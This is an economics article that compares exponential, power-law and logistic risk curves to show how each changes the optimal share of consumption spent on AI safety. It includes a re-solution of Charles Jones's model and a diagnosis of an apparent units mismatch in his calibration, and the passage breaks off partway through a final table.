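# How the assumed shape of the risk curve changes the optimal AI safety budget

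## The budget problem and the three curves

Economists who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) treat safety as something a society can buy. Each year the society gives up part of its consumption to pay for research, testing, oversight and other precautions, which lowers the probability of a catastrophe. The optimal safety budget is the level of spending at which one more dollar of precaution yields exactly one dollar of benefit. To find it, an economist needs a value for what a catastrophe would destroy and an assumption about how much each level of spending would lower the risk. This assumption is the risk curve r(s), which gives the probability of catastrophe over some period when a share s of consumption goes to safety each year.

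Nobody has observed such a curve. At best, experts can judge how large the risk is at today's spending and how much a little more spending would reduce it. Those judgements give one point on the curve and the slope at that point. They don't determine the rest of the curve, and the optimal budget may be far from today's.

An illustrative calculation, not taken from any published model, shows how much the choice of curve can matter. Suppose a society spends 0.1% of its consumption on safety, the risk of catastrophe over the next decade is 1%, and increasing safety spending by 1% would cut that risk by 0.05%, from 1% to 0.9995%. An exponential curve, on which each extra unit of spending removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, fits these assumptions. So does a power-law curve, on which each doubling of spending removes the same fraction. With a standard American value for survival, the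 optimal budget is about 4.5% of consumption a year on the exponential curve and about 0.8% on the power-law curve.

### What survival is worth

The value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Governments use such figures to decide whether a road barrier or a pollution rule is worth its cost. The current version of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the figure at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

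The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this figure to the AI budget in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He points out that at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. He also divides the $10 million by annual consumption per person, $56,000 in 2023, and finds that survival is worth about 180 years of consumption.

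If a society pays for safety over ten years, that value comes to 18 for each year. This is the value-of-life term, v, defined as the value of survival, in years of consumption, divided by the number of years over which the society pays. The figure is uncertain. Using the US Department of Transportation's 2023 value of a statistical life, $13.2 million, and the same consumption figure would raise v from 18 to about 24. Both estimates count only people alive now, and giving any weight to future generations would raise v further.

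### Probabilities, hazard rates and elasticities

Jones models a one-time risk at the end of a period of perhaps ten years, so a single probability describes it. Other economists use a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use a hazard rate in *Existential Risk and Growth* because they follow a civilisation over centuries, and its chance of surviving depends on the hazard added up over that time.

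Converting between the two takes some care, since a final catastrophe can happen only once. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start from a 17% risk of global catastrophe over a century and, assuming the same risk in every decade, get 1.85% per decade. Simple division would give 1.7%. If H is the hazard added up over a period, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). When H is 0.01, the probability is 0.995% and the distinction hardly matters, but it matters a good deal when the risk is large. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses a reference probability of 75% for a period of very fast AI development, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50%, not 37.5%. Below, "risk" alone means the probability over the whole period.

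The elasticity of risk, η, is the percentage fall in risk when safety spending rises by one percent. In symbols,

η(s) = −r′(s) · s / r(s),

where r′(s) is the slope of the risk curve. With a risk of 1% and an elasticity of 0.2, ten percent more spending lowers the risk by about 2% of itself, to 0.98%. Because an elasticity is a ratio of percentages, it does not depend on the currency or the size of the economy. It does depend on where spending starts, and this can mislead. One percent more of a tiny budget is very little money, so a low elasticity at today's spending is quite compatible with dollars that do a great deal of good.

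### The planner's condition

The simplest planner chooses s to minimise

s + v · r(s),

the yearly cost of safety plus the expected loss from catastrophe, both as shares of a year's consumption. The problem is not peculiar to AI. Gordon and Loeb set up the same one in 2002 for a firm that protects its data, and Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, restates it: the firm weighs money spent on security against the expected loss from a breach.

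A small increase in spending costs one unit per unit spent and saves −v · r′(s). If the best budget is neither zero nor everything, cost and saving must be equal there, so −v · r′(s) = 1. Multiplying both sides by s and using the definition of elasticity gives the optimum condition:

v · r(s) · η(s) = s.

The optimal share of consumption equals the value of survival, times the risk that remains, times the elasticity. Jones derives nearly the same equation, with s/(1 − s) instead of s, because he measures survival against the consumption left after society pays for safety. For a budget of 1%, s/(1 − s) is about 1.01%. His rough calculation multiplies by the full 180 years of consumption instead of 18, so its result is not directly comparable with the numbers here.

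In the condition, r and η are the risk and elasticity at the optimal budget, which spending has not yet reached. Using today's values from the opening example instead would give a budget of 18 × 1% × 0.05, or 0.9% of consumption. On the power-law curve this is nearly right, because the elasticity stays at 0.05 and the risk falls only slightly as spending rises to the optimum. On the exponential curve it is far too low, because the elasticity climbs to more than 2 by the time spending reaches the optimum.

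Jones notes that his rough calculation, which assumes an elasticity of at least 0.01, ignores these changes. When he solves the full model for a dozen sets of parameters, the elasticity at the optimum ranges from 0.058 to 0.70, even though he uses the same type of curve throughout.

The value of removing the whole risk does not depend on the curve. In the example, it is v times 1%, or 18% of consumption a year. Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate a figure of this kind from a growth model in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid existential risk, even on the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimates of that risk. The value of removing the whole risk is the most that safety could be worth, but setting a budget also requires knowing how much risk each level of spending would remove.

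### Three curves through one point

For a fair comparison, the curves must match on what experts can judge. Every curve must therefore pass through the calibration point (s₀, r₀), where s₀ is today's spending and r₀ is today's risk, with the same elasticity η at that point.

| Curve | Risk at spending s | Elasticity at spending s | What η at s₀ fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | r₀ · e^(−k(s − s₀)) | k · s | k = η/s₀ |
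| Power law | r₀ · (s/s₀)^(−η) | η at every level | the exponent, η |
| Logistic | R / (1 + e^(a(s − m))) | a · s · (1 − r(s)/R) | a and m, but only once R is given |

The exponential curve has one free parameter, k, which sets how quickly risk falls. Its elasticity, k · s, grows in proportion to spending. Setting the elasticity equal to η at s₀ gives k = η/s₀, which is 0.05/0.001 = 50 in the example. Each additional percentage point of consumption spent on safety then removes about 39% of the remaining risk.

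On the power-law curve, the elasticity equals the exponent η, so a single judgement of η applies at every budget. In the example, doubling the budget from 0.1% to 0.2% of consumption removes 3.4% of the risk. Going from 0.2% to 0.4% costs twice as much and removes 3.4% of the remaining risk. Close to zero spending, the formula gives a probability above one, but the budgets at issue are all far larger than that.

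The logistic curve is S-shaped, so as spending rises, risk falls slowly, then fast, then slowly again. It might describe a research field that needs people and tools before it produces much. R is the level the risk falls from, m is the spending at which it has fallen to half of R, and a sets the steepness. The calibration point and its elasticity give only two equations for these three unknowns, so R can vary. In the example, setting R at 2% makes a equal to 100, while setting it at 1.1% makes a equal to 550 and the drop far more abrupt. Both curves match today's risk and elasticity. As R grows very large, a approaches 50 and the logistic curve turns into the exponential one.

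Any of these curves can also have a floor, a part of the risk that no amount of spending removes. Jones adds one to an exponential curve.

### The benefit-cost ratio at today's spending

The condition for an optimum also yields a test of whether today's budget is too small. One more unit of spending at s₀ lowers the risk by r₀ · η/s₀, and each unit of risk is worth v. The benefit-cost ratio at the calibration point is therefore

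M = v · r₀ · η / s₀.

In the example M is 18 × 0.01 × 0.05/0.001 = 9, so the next dollar buys nine dollars' worth of safety. Whatever the rest of the curve looks like, the society gains by spending a little more when M is above 1 and a little less when M is below 1.

If M is exactly 1, then v · r₀ · η = s₀, which is the optimum condition at today's spending. Every curve that passes through the calibration point with elasticity η satisfies the condition there. The condition has only one solution if each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. This is true of both the exponential and power-law curves, so the optimal budget is s₀ whichever of them is right. A logistic curve can give a different optimum, because where it is steepening, a budget that satisfies the condition is worse than slightly smaller or larger budgets.

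Disagreement over budgets thus begins when M moves away from 1, and most economists who have looked at AI safety believe it is far above 1. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said he could not name the exact sum but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026). A local elasticity can support that statement, but the exact sum depends on the part of the curve between today's budget and the best one.

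### Where the formulas come from

Economists chose these forms largely for convenience. The exponential and power-law curves have few parameters, and solving the simple planner's condition with either takes a line or two of algebra. Both also imply diminishing returns, which most economists find plausible because a sensible planner would buy the most effective precautions first.

A more substantial argument for the exponential assumes that a catastrophe happens only if every safeguard fails, and that the safeguards fail independently, each with the same probability. If that probability is one half, two safeguards leave a quarter of the original risk and three leave an eighth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive an exponential hazard function from similar assumptions in an appendix. The argument fails if the safeguards share a weakness, because their failures are then not independent.

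Their main model uses a function with constant elasticity, which they say they chose "for clarity". Its elasticity is constant with respect to the share of consumption that society keeps, 1 − s, not the share it spends on safety, so it is not the power-law curve above, although the name could suggest that. For small budgets, such a function is close to an exponential in s.

Research on computer security shows how much a spending limit can depend on a formula chosen for convenience. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves, one of a power-law type and one exponential, and found that in both a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. They left open whether this limit held for every curve that met their conditions, which included diminishing returns. Willemson constructed curves that met the same conditions but had optimal spending arbitrarily close to 50% of the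 expected loss. When he relaxed a technical smoothness requirement, it came close to 100%. He also saw no reason to think that either of Gordon and Loeb's families described any real case.

Most studies of AI risk assume one type of curve and vary its parameters. Jones runs ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the period, all on the same type of curve. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan likewise treats the productivity of safety research as unknown but assumes that the hazard falls exponentially with safety knowledge, halving with each additional 0.69 units. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do try other functions, but to see whether risk still rises and then falls as a society grows richer. No published study appears to match exponential, power-law and logistic curves at one point and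 compare the resulting budgets, remaining risk and welfare, so worked calculations are the only way to see how far they diverge.

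## Jones's exponential curve with a floor

Jones's model is the easiest published one to solve again with a different curve, because its society makes a single decision about a single risk. Jones reports the remaining risk and the elasticity at the optimum for each of a dozen cases. Those two numbers are enough to draw a power-law curve through the same point and check which of his results still hold.

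Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so Jones asks whether a similar sacrifice would make sense. The pandemic shows how much people will give up to survive, but Jones also needs a risk curve to estimate how much the same spending would reduce the risk from AI.

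### The one-period problem

A typical person has an income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest. At the end of the period a catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x). Otherwise people go on to a future worth V. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V,

where u is the satisfaction, or utility, that consumption brings, and β discounts the future. Jones sets income and population to 1, so x is also the share of GDP that goes to safety. His model has no investment, which makes GDP and consumption the same thing.

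The simple planner in the previous section counted every dollar of cost equally. Jones instead assumes that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, so each further dollar spent on safety reduces welfare by more than the last. An extra dollar of consumption is worth four times as much to a society that has given up half its income as to one that has given up nothing. This makes very large safety budgets less worthwhile, whatever the shape of the risk curve.

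Jones's risk curve is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · e^(−αNx).

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, which leaves a floor of (1 − φ)δ₀. N people each spend x, and α sets how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half, so no budget can bring the risk below 0.5%.

### What a year's GDP would buy

Jones chooses α by assuming that spending an entire year's GDP on safety would eliminate half of the removable risk, a share he calls ξ. In slides he presented in August 2025, he states this assumption as a reduction in risk from 1% to 0.75%.

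If the period lasts T years, a year's GDP is 1/T of the period's income. Setting x = 1/T in the curve gives e^(−αN/T) = 1 − ξ, and therefore

αN = −T · ln(1 − ξ).

For a ten-year period and ξ = 0.5, αN is 6.93, so each additional 1% of GDP spent every year of the decade removes about 6.7% of the remaining removable risk.

Jones offers no evidence for the value of one half, and it is hard to see where evidence could come from. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) guessed that all the AI companies together spend perhaps a billion dollars a year on safety, and he called the effect of another billion on the risk "a tricky question". The calibration instead assumes the effect of spending a year's American GDP, about $31 trillion, which is some thirty thousand times larger. The exponential formula then determines the effect of every smaller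 budget. A different formula with the same assumption about a year's GDP would imply a different effect for the next billion.

The remaining input is the value of survival, which Jones first sets at 180 years of consumption and then reduces twice. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left when the risk arrives ten years later, which lowers the figure to 135. Discounting at 1% a year lowers it to about 122.

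### The baseline budget and its variations

With these numbers, the optimal budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is two thirds of the largest reduction that spending could achieve. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Optimal budget (% of GDP) | Remaining risk (%) | Elasticity at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 | 0.275 |
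| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 | 0.207 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 | 0.268 |
| Only 20% of the risk removable | 5.9 | 0.93 | 0.058 |
| 80% of the risk removable | 20.8 | 0.39 | 0.701 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 | 0.074 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 | 0.237 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 | 0.207 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62 | 0.277 |
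| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 | 0.209 |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 | 0.277 |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5 | 0.56 | 0.234 |

Every budget in the table is above 5% of GDP. More effective spending does not always raise the optimal budget. The optimum falls when spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, because safety spending then buys too little risk reduction. It also falls when that spending would remove 80%, because a smaller budget is then enough to remove most of the removable risk.

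The floor caps the elasticity, which on a pure exponential curve would grow without limit as spending rises. On Jones's baseline curve, the elasticity is z/(1 + e^z), where z is 6.93 times the share of GDP spent. It peaks at 0.278 when spending reaches about 18% of GDP, then falls because the floor makes up more and more of the remaining risk. As long as half the risk is removable, changing the value of life or the effectiveness of spending cannot raise the elasticity above 0.278. The only case in the table above this limit, at 0.701, is the one in which Jones lowers the floor.

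### The rough formula against the full solution

With an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180, Jones's rough calculation gives a budget of 1.8% of GDP. The full solution gives a budget almost nine times larger.

At the optimum, the elasticity has risen from 0.01 to 0.275, the risk has fallen to 0.67%, and the value of life has fallen to about 103 years of consumption. The value of life falls partly because of the reductions for age and discounting, and partly because giving up 15.8% of consumption makes what remains more valuable. The product of the three numbers is 18.8%, which is the ratio of safety spending to remaining consumption when the budget is 15.8%. Nearly all of the increase in the product comes from the elasticity.

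Jones presents an elasticity of 0.01 as a plausible lower bound, which holds at his optimum but not at small budgets. His baseline curve has an elasticity of about 0.0001 at a budget of $1 billion and reaches 0.01 only when spending approaches 0.3% of GDP. In slides for a July 2025 meeting, Jones instead used an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, which gives the same 1.8%. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, writes optimal spending per person as the elasticity times $100,000, with two question marks over the step that sets the elasticity at 0.01.

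### Why a third of the simulated budgets are zero

In Jones's ten million simulations, the initial risk ranges from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 1, the effectiveness ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period's length from 5 to 20 years. The optimal budget averages 8.1% of GDP and is zero in 33.1% of the runs.

Jones attributes the zeros to a small risk that spending does little to reduce. The shape of the curve also matters. An exponential has a finite slope at zero spending, which limits how much the first dollar can reduce the risk. Each later dollar reduces it less, so if the first dollar isn't worth spending, the optimal budget is zero.

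In the baseline, the first dollar buys about $4.20 worth of safety, although Jones's simpler approximation gives $3. If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the first dollar buys only 42 cents' worth, and the optimal budget falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

The optimal budget also rises quickly once the first dollar is worth spending. If that dollar buys $1.10 worth of safety, the baseline curve implies a budget of about 1.1% of GDP. This explains why fewer than 2% of the simulation runs have an optimal budget between zero and 1% of GDP. The budget is zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. Jones similarly finds that his map of the input combinations that justify spending at least 0.5% of GDP looks almost the same when the threshold is zero.

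More concern for the future, or more risk, makes zero budgets less common but doesn't eliminate them. When Jones gives some weight to a future population as large as today's, the average budget rises to 18.4% and the share of zero budgets falls to 15.0%. When he lets the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average budget is 20.7% and the share of zero budgets is 12.8%.

With a power-law curve, optimal spending would never be zero. The curve becomes infinitely steep as spending approaches zero, so the first dollar is always worth spending, however small the risk or the value of life. Growth models that assume an infinite slope at zero share this property. Neither curve is obviously right for a real safety programme. The first few million dollars may pay for very effective work, but the effect of each dollar is still finite.

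### A power law through Jones's optimum

The following calculation is not in Jones's paper. It keeps his model and replaces only the risk curve. The new curve is a power law that passes through his baseline optimum, with a remaining risk of 0.67% at a budget of 15.8% and an elasticity of 0.275:

r(s) = 0.67% · (s/0.158)^(−0.275).

The two curves have the same height and slope at that point, so the power law also gives a baseline budget of 15.8%. The two budgets can differ only when another input changes.

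| Change from the baseline | Jones's curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Twice the risk | 23.2% | 23.5% |
| One and a half times the value of life | 20.2% | 20.1% |
| Half the value of life | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| A tenth of the risk | 0 | 3.2% |

For larger stakes the budgets are almost identical, partly by coincidence. Jones's baseline optimum lies close to the spending level where his elasticity peaks, and the elasticity barely changes near its peak. It stays between 0.23 and 0.28 when spending is between 10% and 30% of GDP, so his curve behaves much like a power law over this range.

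The two curves diverge when spending is below 10% of GDP. The elasticity of Jones's curve falls towards zero as spending does, while the power law's stays at 0.275. If the value of life is halved, optimal spending is about two percentage points higher under the power law than under Jones's curve. If the risk is a tenth as large, optimal spending is 3.2% of GDP under the power law and zero under Jones's curve. For the United States, that difference is about a trillion dollars a year.

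The two curves also imply different levels of risk today. At a budget of 0.1% of GDP, the risk is just under 1% on Jones's curve and 2.7% on the power law. Someone who is confident that today's risk is 1% would reject this power law, even though it matches Jones's curve exactly at a budget of 15.8%. No society has ever spent that much on AI safety, so this match is a weak reason to accept either curve. The comparison tests how much Jones's variations depend on his formula. Judging today's risk would require curves that match at today's spending.

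### A problem with the units

The baseline budget looks too large when costs and benefits are compared in dollars. Jones puts American GDP per person at around $85,000 a year. By his calibration, spending all of it for one year would lower each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000, less than a third of the amount spent.

On an exponential curve, the first dollar buys more safety than this average, but still only about 41 cents' worth. Every later dollar buys less, so the best budget would be zero.

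Jones's optimal budget of 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It removes 0.33 percentage points of risk, worth $33,000 per person. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. His budget costs more than two and a half times that amount and removes only two thirds of the removable risk.

The discrepancy appears to come from mismatched units in the March 2025 version. When Jones chooses α, he counts a year's GDP as 1/T of the period's income, so one unit is ten years of income. But he sets the value of life at 180 units, each equal to one year's consumption. In ten-year units, the value of life would be 18, or about 12.2 after his reductions for age and discounting.

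Dividing the value of life by ten corrects the mismatch. So does treating x as a share of a single year's income, which leaves the value of life at 122 but lowers αN from 6.93 to 0.693. Either way, the safety bought by the first dollar is worth 42 cents in the model, down from $4.20, and the optimal baseline budget is zero.

Lashkari's dollar formula leads to a similar conclusion. It multiplies the elasticity by $100,000, and the elasticity never exceeds 0.278 on Jones's baseline curve, so total spending at an optimum cannot exceed $27,800 per person. Spread over ten years, this is about 3% of GDP a year, far below 15.8%.

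Jones does spread the value of survival over time in his introduction, where he divides a willingness to pay of $100,000 per person over ten or twenty years and gets 5–10% of income a year, before allowing for how effective the spending is. The problem seems confined to the numerical model, but that model produces the 15.8% budget, the other budgets in his table and the simulations.

No correction appears to have been published. An earlier version from January 2025 has the same calibration and the same 15.8%, and Jones's slides from August 2025 keep the calibration and the results. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025) is now a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and its abstract repeats that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. Neither Lashkari nor the chapter's other discussant raises the question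 of units. The diagnosis therefore rests on recalculating the model, and Jones may have intended an interpretation that reconciles the two measures.

If the diagnosis is right, the choice of curve matters even more. Dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing the risk by ten. With either change, Jones's curve gives a baseline budget of zero, and the power law through his original optimum gives about 3.2% of GDP. The 3.2% figure depends heavily on where the curves meet. A power law that matches Jones's curve at a budget of 1% of GDP, where its elasticity is only 0.033, gives an optimum of about 0.4%.

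An approximate calculation with Jones's ranges suggests that the correction would also raise the share of simulation runs in which the best budget is zero, from 33.1% in his results to more than 80%.

The optimal budget is large again if the risk is higher. With consistent units, the first dollar spent on Jones's curve breaks even at an initial risk of about 2.4%. At 5%, the optimal budget is 8.3% of GDP, because the risk is five times that in his original baseline and the value of life is a tenth, which makes the stakes half as large. A 5% risk isn't an extreme assumption. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and he describes his own 1% as relatively conservative.

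The same reasoning applies to the smaller sum Jones recommends in public. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of American GDP, or $100 billion, on safety. In consistent units, his baseline curve does not justify that much spending if the risk is 1%, but it justifies far more if the risk is 5%.

### What economists and others have said about the chapter

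Published comments on the chapter have mostly been about the value of survival and the politics of paying for it. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), Judith Chevalier compares Jones's numbers with what governments spend on protection from asteroids, which could also cause human extinction. She estimates that an American programme costing about $3 billion lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that is about 4,000 lives saved in expectation, at about $0.75 million each. The corresponding benchmark in Jones's paper is $7.5 million.

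Chevalier's estimate also depends on the shape of a risk curve. She assumes that every dollar spent on asteroid defence removed the same amount of risk, and notes that diminishing returns would raise the implied value of a life. She guesses that the programme halved the risk. If the risk fell exponentially, the last dollar removed less risk than the average dollar, and a government willing to spend it must have valued a life at about $1.1 million, which is still far below the benchmark.

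She suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may find small probabilities hard to grasp. Countries also have a reason to let others pay, since every country benefits when any one of them deflects an asteroid. These points bear on whether governments would pay for a large safety budget, but they give no reason to think that Jones has the wrong risk curve.

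Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be separated from decisions about how intensively to develop AI, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. If a precaution delays useful technology, the lost benefits count against it as well as the money spent. He also raises the possibility that the planner is averse to ambiguity. Such a planner, unable to settle on one risk function, considers a set of them and chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome. The set could include curves of different shapes, a kind of uncertainty that Jones's simulations leave out.

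The most direct challenge came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), who asked how much risk reduction per dollar the paper assumed. The commenter also feared that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing, because people in the field already accuse one another of increasing the risk. If so, the risk curve could slope upwards over part of its range. Exponential, power-law and logistic curves, as economists use them here, all assume that more spending never increases risk.

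## Exponential and power-law curves matched at today's spending

Jones fixed his risk curve by assuming how far risk would fall if an entire year's GDP were spent on safety, which nobody can judge from experience. An economist could instead give an exponential curve and a power-law curve the same risk and elasticity at today's spending, then solve the simple planner's problem for each. The budgets below are illustrative calculations, not published results.

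Suppose the risk of catastrophe over the next decade is 1%, survival is worth 18 years of consumption for each year of payment, and safety spending is 0.01% of consumption. American consumption is about $19 trillion a year ($56,000 per person for 340 million people), so safety spending is about $1.9 billion a year. Suppose also that the elasticity is 0.1, ten times Jones's lower bound.

One percent more spending would then cost about $19 million a year and lower the risk from 1% to 0.999%. That reduction is worth about $3.4 billion a year, so the benefit-cost ratio M is 180. Both curves imply that society spends far too little, but they give different optimal budgets.

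### The two budgets

On the power-law curve the elasticity is η at every budget, so the optimum condition is

v · r₀ · (s/s₀)^(−η) · η = s.

Dividing both sides by s₀ turns the constants on the left into M. Collecting the powers of s/s₀ then gives the optimal budget s* as a multiple of today's:

s*/s₀ = M^(1/(1+η)).

On the exponential curve, each unit of spending removes k times the remaining risk, where k = η/s₀. The last dollar is worth exactly its cost when

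v · k · r₀ · e^(−k(s − s₀)) = 1.

The product v · k · r₀ is M again. Taking logarithms gives

s*/s₀ = 1 + ln(M)/η.

With M at 180 and η at 0.1, the optimal budget is 112 times today's spending under the power law and 53 times under the exponential. The next table gives results for this case and two others with the same risk and elasticity but larger spending today.

| Today's spending (% of consumption) | M | Power-law budget | Remaining risk | Exponential budget | Remaining risk |
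|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 180 | 1.12% | 0.62% | 0.53% | 0.006% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 1.38% | 0.77% | 2.99% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.71% | 0.95% | 6.88% | 0.56% |

For the United States, the budgets in the top row are about $214 billion and $101 billion a year. Both are below the minimum of $310 billion, or 1% of GDP, that Gilson reports from Jones's modelling. Replacing the simple planner's constant value of a dollar with Jones's utility function makes little difference to small budgets but more to large ones. It lowers the 1.12% budget to 1.10% and the 6.88% budget to about 5.7%.

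The curves differ much more in the remaining risk than in the optimal budget. In the top row, the exponential planner spends half as much as the power-law planner but removes more than 99% of the risk, while the power-law planner removes 38%. On the exponential curve, the value of another dollar is proportional to the remaining risk. If the next dollar is worth $180 today, the planner therefore keeps spending until the risk falls to 1/180 of today's level.

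The expected loss from catastrophe is the remaining risk times v. At any optimum, this loss equals the budget divided by the elasticity at that point. On the power law, the loss is 11.2% of consumption a year, ten times the safety budget, but further spending is still not worthwhile. On the exponential curve, it is 0.1% of consumption, because the elasticity has risen from 0.1 at today's spending to 5.3 at the optimum.

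An elasticity of 5.3 means that 1% more spending would remove more than 5% of the remaining risk. The highest elasticity in any of Jones's dozen cases is 0.70. The exponential curve implies that about $100 billion a year would remove nearly all the risk from AI, which is hard to believe when the judgement behind the curve concerned the effect of another $19 million. But the power law extrapolates just as far, and that judgement gives no better support to its prediction that large budgets would reduce risk less.

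### Why the ranking reverses

The power law gives the larger budget in the top row of the table, and the exponential does in the other two rows. The ranking changes when M is about 61. With these inputs, that corresponds to current spending of 0.029% of consumption, or about $5.6 billion a year in the United States.

The reason is that the value of another dollar falls at different rates on the two curves. At today's spending, another dollar is worth M times its cost, so the planner stops adding money when that value has fallen to 1/M of today's level. At ten times today's spending, another dollar removes 41% as much risk as it does today on the exponential curve, but only 8% as much on the power law. At 42 times today's spending, the figure is 1.6% on both curves. At a hundred times, it is 0.005% on the exponential and 0.6% on the power law.

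If M is 18, the planner stops when another dollar reduces risk 5.6% as much as it does today. The power law reaches that level when spending is 14 times today's, and the exponential reaches it at 30 times. If M is 180, the planner continues until another dollar reduces risk 0.56% as much as it does today. By then, another dollar already reduces risk less under the exponential than under the power law, because so little risk is left to remove.

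Moderate increases in spending therefore look better under an exponential curve than under a power law, but very large increases look worse. This means that neither curve is always the cautious choice for an economist assessing a large budget.

The ranking reverses at an M of about 122 for an elasticity of 0.05, 33 for 0.2 and 17 for 0.5. Changing the elasticity also changes M itself, so the optimal budgets can change a lot. With today's spending at 0.01% of consumption and Jones's lower bound of 0.01 for the elasticity, the exponential budget is 2.9% and the power-law budget is 0.17%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponential budget is 0.15% and the power-law budget is 0.93%.

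Under the exponential curve, more effective spending lowers the optimal budget throughout this range because the planner needs less money to remove almost all the risk. Under the power law, the optimal budget first rises with the elasticity and then falls. Anyone who argues for a larger safety budget because current work is more effective than people think is implicitly assuming the power law.

### How fast the elasticity changes

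The curves differ in one number, ζ, which the calibration point does not determine. ζ is the percentage change in the elasticity when spending rises by one percent. It is 0 for the power law, because the elasticity is constant, and 1 for the exponential, because the elasticity grows in proportion to spending.

To see how ζ enters the budget, take logarithms of the optimum condition:

ln v + ln r(s) + ln η(s) = ln s.

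Now suppose v rises by one percent and the optimal budget responds by b percent. The higher budget lowers the risk by η · b percent and changes the elasticity by ζ · b percent. For the condition to hold again, 1 − η · b + ζ · b must equal b, and so

b = 1/(1 + η − ζ).

Here η and ζ are the values at the optimal budget. The rule applies to any smooth risk curve as long as ζ is less than 1 + η at that budget. If ζ were larger, each further dollar would remove more risk than the one before, and the planner would not stop there. Changing the risk by the same proportion at every level of spending has the same effect as changing v.

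On the power law with an elasticity of 0.1, a one percent increase in the value of survival raises the budget by about 0.91 percent (1/1.1), whatever the budget is. On the exponential curve, the percentage increase in the budget is 1 divided by the elasticity at the optimum. When M is 1, the optimum is today's spending and the elasticity is 0.1, so the budget rises by about ten percent. When M is 180, it rises by about 0.19 percent.

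As M rises from 1, the exponential budget grows faster in percentage terms than the power-law budget until M reaches e (about 2.7), and more slowly after that. This threshold is the same for every starting elasticity. The power-law budget overtakes the exponential budget when M is about 61.

The rule also determines how much other disagreements matter. With M at 180, raising v from 18 to 24 increases the power-law budget from 1.12% to 1.46% of consumption, but the exponential budget only from 0.53% to 0.56%. Giving weight to future generations likewise raises the power-law budget much more than the exponential one. Philosophical arguments about how much survival is worth would therefore change the power-law budget almost in proportion, but would hardly affect the exponential budget, because on that curve the planner already removes nearly all the risk.

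On Jones's exponential curve with a floor, ζ is zero at the spending level where the elasticity peaks, which is close to his baseline optimum. A curve's name is therefore a poor guide to its response, which depends on the value of ζ in the range of spending where the optimum falls.

### Between and beyond the two curves

Nothing requires ζ to be 0 or 1. A curve on which it is constant at some other value, and which still passes through the calibration point with elasticity η, has the formula

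r(s) = r₀ · exp(−(η/ζ) · ((s/s₀)^ζ − 1)).

Setting ζ to 1 gives the exponential, and the formula approaches the power law as ζ approaches 0. If ζ is 0.5, each doubling of spending raises the elasticity by 41%. If ζ is −0.25, each doubling lowers the elasticity by 16%, as might happen if a research field ran short of capable people. The next table gives the optimal budgets for several values of ζ, again with a risk of 1%, an elasticity of 0.1 and v at 18.

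| ζ | Budget if today's spending is 0.01% | Budget if it is 0.1% | Budget if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.52% | 0.88% | 1.55% |
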